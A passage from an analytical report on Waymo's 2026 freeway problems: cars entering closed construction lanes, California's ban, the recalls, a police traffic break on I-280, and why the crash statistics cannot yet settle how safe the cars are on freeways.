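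| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| By 17 November | Waymo pauses driverless freeway driving in its other markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls, one of them for closed freeway lanes |

A recall here means a software change, because Waymo owns all the cars. Passenger trips on freeways resumed later than the table implies. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) was still describing the restart on 29 July.

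California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited in its order an incident in which three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) dates it to 5 November, but the recall notice describes three cars entering coned-off lanes on 9 November. These may be the same three cars with one wrong date, or there may have been two incidents within a week. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, so the incident that the recall notice dates to 9 November would have happened after that fix.

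The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the agency also cited the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents, which hadn't stopped the problem. To return to the freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

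Waymo replied that none of these incidents had caused an injury or a collision. It is still testing on freeways with a specialist in the car, and its driverless cars still carry passengers on surface streets. The November recall covers all 4,488 of its cars. The June one covered only the fifth generation of its driving system, because the others couldn't drive on freeways without a person. Rivers reports that, as of 30 November, Waymo's only fix for closed lanes was keeping its cars off the freeway.

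### Why a closed lane looks like a good gap

All the methods for choosing a gap in this report check whether there is enough room, so something else in the software has to rule out a closed lane. A closed lane has no following driver who would have to brake, so it passes the one-second rule, the UN formula and RSS, often by hundreds of metres. The safety filter in Mosaic, which rejects paths that lead to a collision within two seconds, would also accept an empty closed lane until a parked truck or a worker came within range.

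According to NHTSA's June recall report, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, didn't recognize the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning error, since the car may have detected the cones and driven between them anyway to avoid another hazard. The second is a perception error. The report doesn't specify how many of the seven cars in the Bay Area made each mistake.

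An example with invented penalties shows how the two interact. Suppose a planner compares three moves, and the lowest penalty wins:

- staying in its lane, close to a truck that is drifting over, costs 10
- braking hard with a car close behind costs 12
- moving into the empty lane costs the penalty for entering a construction zone, multiplied by the probability that the lane is closed

| Penalty for entering a closed lane | Probability the planner gives to "closed" | Cost of moving over | What the car does |
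| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.2 | 8 | enters the closed lane |
| 40 | 0.9 | 36 | stays beside the truck |
| 200 | 0.2 | 40 | stays beside the truck |
| 200 | 0.02 | 4 | enters the closed lane |

Raising the penalty helps when the car partly recognizes the closure, but much less when it barely recognizes it (the last row). With a very large penalty, the car would stay out of an open lane whenever it saw a stray cone, even if entering that lane would avoid a crash.

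Waymo's June fix improved the car's recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one, which limits the harm if the first two measures fail. The company also changed how it tracks planned closures and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that has entered a closure. Closed-lane incidents still happened in October, and the November recall notice again lists poor recognition and a failure to avoid the lanes as causes.

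Merging could be part of the problem, because a lane closure forces every car in that lane to merge into the next one. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars on 18 May, who said it "started freaking out" near where the lanes merged. Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying* adds that, by Slade's account, the car swerved around large trucks, entered a closed road and sped away from police.

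The car may have found no acceptable gap among the trucks and taken the only empty road it could detect. In dense traffic at 25 m/s, with gaps of about 35 m, a planner that requires 55 m finds no usable gap in the open lane, and it would then rate an empty lane behind a row of cones highly. But a passenger can't see how the planner compared its options, and the recall report doesn't identify the hazards that the cars were avoiding. They could have been trucks, debris or something that wasn't there.

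### The traffic break on Interstate 280

In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on spread across the lanes and slow the traffic behind them to clear a stretch of road ahead. On 6 November the California Highway Patrol used one on northbound I-280 to remove debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video of what followed. The driverless car came up to the line of waiting vehicles, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. A patrol car swerved into the opening, and the Waymo moved back among the other vehicles. According to Rivers, it had also driven briefly onto the shoulder.

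It is tempting to conclude that the car mistook a blockade for a gap. That could easily happen, because a police car in a traffic break does what a polite driver does. It slows down and leaves empty road in front of it. Take the Bayesian filter from earlier, in which a driver who will yield slows with probability 0.6 and one who won't slows with probability 0.1. Add a third type, an officer holding the traffic back, who always slows but is as rare as one driver in 1,000. The other two types share the rest equally. These are the planner's beliefs:

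| What the planner has observed | Will yield | Won't yield | Is holding traffic back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| slowing twice | 97% | 3% | 0.5% |
| slowing twice, with flashing lights | 15% | 0.4% | 84% |

The last row uses an assumed probability of 1 in 1,000 that an ordinary slowing driver has flashing lights. A filter without the third type would stay at about 97%, however many lights it detected, because it cannot represent a driver who slows to keep others back. None of the driver types in the planners described earlier (altruistic, competitive, leader and follower) covers a police officer.

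Flashing lights aren't enough to identify a traffic break either, because drivers pass patrol cars with flashing lights all the time, usually when an officer has pulled somebody over onto the shoulder. If the planner had learned that one slowing vehicle in 100 has flashing lights, the probability it assigns to a blockade would reach only 35%. A traffic break differs in that the patrol cars move together across every lane and nobody overtakes them.

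Other explanations fit the video equally well. The car may have treated the stopped line as an obstruction, such as a breakdown, and looked for a way around it. Or it may have identified the patrol cars correctly and then applied a rule for passing emergency vehicles with care. It may have hesitated because the planner was uncertain, or only because the opening was shrinking as it recalculated. No one can tell which explanations are right from a video taken from another car, but Waymo's logs could show it.

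Each explanation needs a different fix. Engineers would add a driver type if the planner lacked the right one, or change its rule for emergency vehicles if that rule was wrong. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detects a possible construction zone, and there may have been nothing on I-280 to trigger that. Requiring a larger gap would not help in any of these cases, because the road beyond the patrol cars was empty.

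Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that driving is hard for software because it is partly a social activity, in which people improvise an order when the normal rules stop applying. Hogan, too, was puzzled by a first traffic break, but slowed down and stayed behind the police, as nearly anyone would. Waymo's other November recall fits this argument. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection and then something blocked the officer from view.

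However, the social skill missing on I-280 is simpler than the one needed to merge from a ramp. A merging car has to estimate how willing a particular driver is to let it in, whereas a car at a traffic break has to recognize one signal that always means the same thing. A fixed rule could handle the traffic break, provided the car's perception system can distinguish a rolling blockade from a patrol car on the shoulder.

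### How often do driverless cars crash on freeways?

Waymo's published safety figures are good, but they combine all kinds of road. Sataua reports that the company's cars drove more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

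These totals don't separate out freeways or merges. Most of the miles were driven in cities, and the pedestrian figure reflects this, since freeways have hardly any pedestrians. The Autopian's *Waymo report suggests automated vehicles are better at avoiding crashes than humans* covers an earlier comparison over 56.7 million miles, which found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer crashes that injured cyclists. The article attributes those results to driving in a city environment rather than on highways.

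The city result may not carry over to merges. Waymo credits its record to avoiding crashes caused by impairment, distraction and error. That advantage is largest when the Waymo has to react. When it merges in front of another car, the one who has to react is usually a human driver, who can still be distracted.

Scanlon and colleagues consider 21 to 75 million freeway miles necessary to demonstrate a 25% reduction in crashes. That is 8 to 28% of all the miles Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo probably hadn't driven that far on freeways, because passengers had used its freeway service for only about six months by then. A larger reduction can be demonstrated in fewer miles, because the distance needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the reduction. If the freeway reduction were 80%, as in the city figures, 2 to 7 million miles might be enough. Demonstrating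 the same reduction in sideways crashes, which are three to five times rarer, would take roughly 6 to 37 million miles. Even that might not be enough to judge merging at ramps, because most sideways crashes happen elsewhere.

Driverless trucks could supply this evidence faster per vehicle, because they spend most of their time on freeways. But even if each truck drove 1,000 miles every day, a fleet of 100 would need between seven months and two years to cover 21 to 75 million miles. Little of the evidence would also apply to cars, since a loaded truck accelerates slowly and needs a much longer gap to merge.

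Mileage data also goes out of date. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove. This is a bigger problem for freeways than for cities. Waymo changed its freeway software in June and again in November, each time because of a failure, so the miles before June were driven by a version it no longer uses.

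Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in autonomous vehicle safety, is more sceptical. In a reply on his site, he called Waymo's claims overstated and wrote that it will be years before anyone really knows how the net statistics turn out at scale. He described a tension between a possible overall gain in safety and specific unsafe behaviours, such as those that endanger schoolchildren. Waymo says its data already confirm that it is making roads safer.

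Their disagreement matters less for the freeway ban than it might seem, because a fleet with a low rate of injury crashes can still drive among construction workers often enough to justify stopping it. The absence of collisions in the autumn's eleven closed-lane incidents doesn't prove much either. By the formula used earlier for clean test records, it is compatible with a chance of collision as high as 24% per incident.

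That formula assumes the incidents are independent, and here they clearly weren't. The thirteen incidents that the recall report lists for April and May happened on three dates, with seven cars going wrong on one of them. Cars with the same software can all fail at the same set of cones until somebody intervenes, whereas one human driver's mistake at a closure doesn't make the next driver likely to repeat it. Shared failures are more dangerous for the people working there, but they are also easier to find and reproduce in a simulator.

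### What the public record leaves out

The number of freeway miles is missing, so nobody outside Waymo can say whether eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days is a lot. Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week, which makes nearly 3 million rides over the 40 days. If one ride in 20 used a freeway, there was an incident about every 13,000 freeway rides, and if one in five did, about every 52,000. There is also no matching figure for people, who sometimes drive into closed lanes too, including when drunk or distracted. The DMV didn't need a comparison to act, but a researcher would need one to judge whether the cars are worse than human drivers.

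For merges, even the count of incidents is missing, because crash reports include only merges that ended in contact. They leave out cases where a driver had to brake at 5 m/s² to let a robotaxi in, or where a robotaxi gave up and took the next exit, as the minivan did in 2018. So a planner could become much more assertive or much more timid without changing the public figures. The complaints about Waymo's driving in San Francisco came from people who happened to be behind one of its cars.

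Reimer points out that remote staff step in when a car has a problem, and the Miami Herald reports that an operator apparently did so during Slade's ride. If an operator helps a stuck car off a ramp, a public record of crashes can't show that the planner failed to merge. Freeway testing with a specialist on board has the same limitation, because a person who takes over in time prevents the crash that would have been counted.

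Waymo could answer most of these questions from measurements its cars already have to make. For each merge, it could record the gap and closing speed when the car crossed the line, the following driver's hardest braking in the next few seconds, and whether the car aborted or a person helped. Researchers could then compare those merges with human merges at the same ramps, recorded by cameras like those near Braunschweig, and count how often each group made the driver behind brake harder than the 3 m/s² that the UN rules allow.
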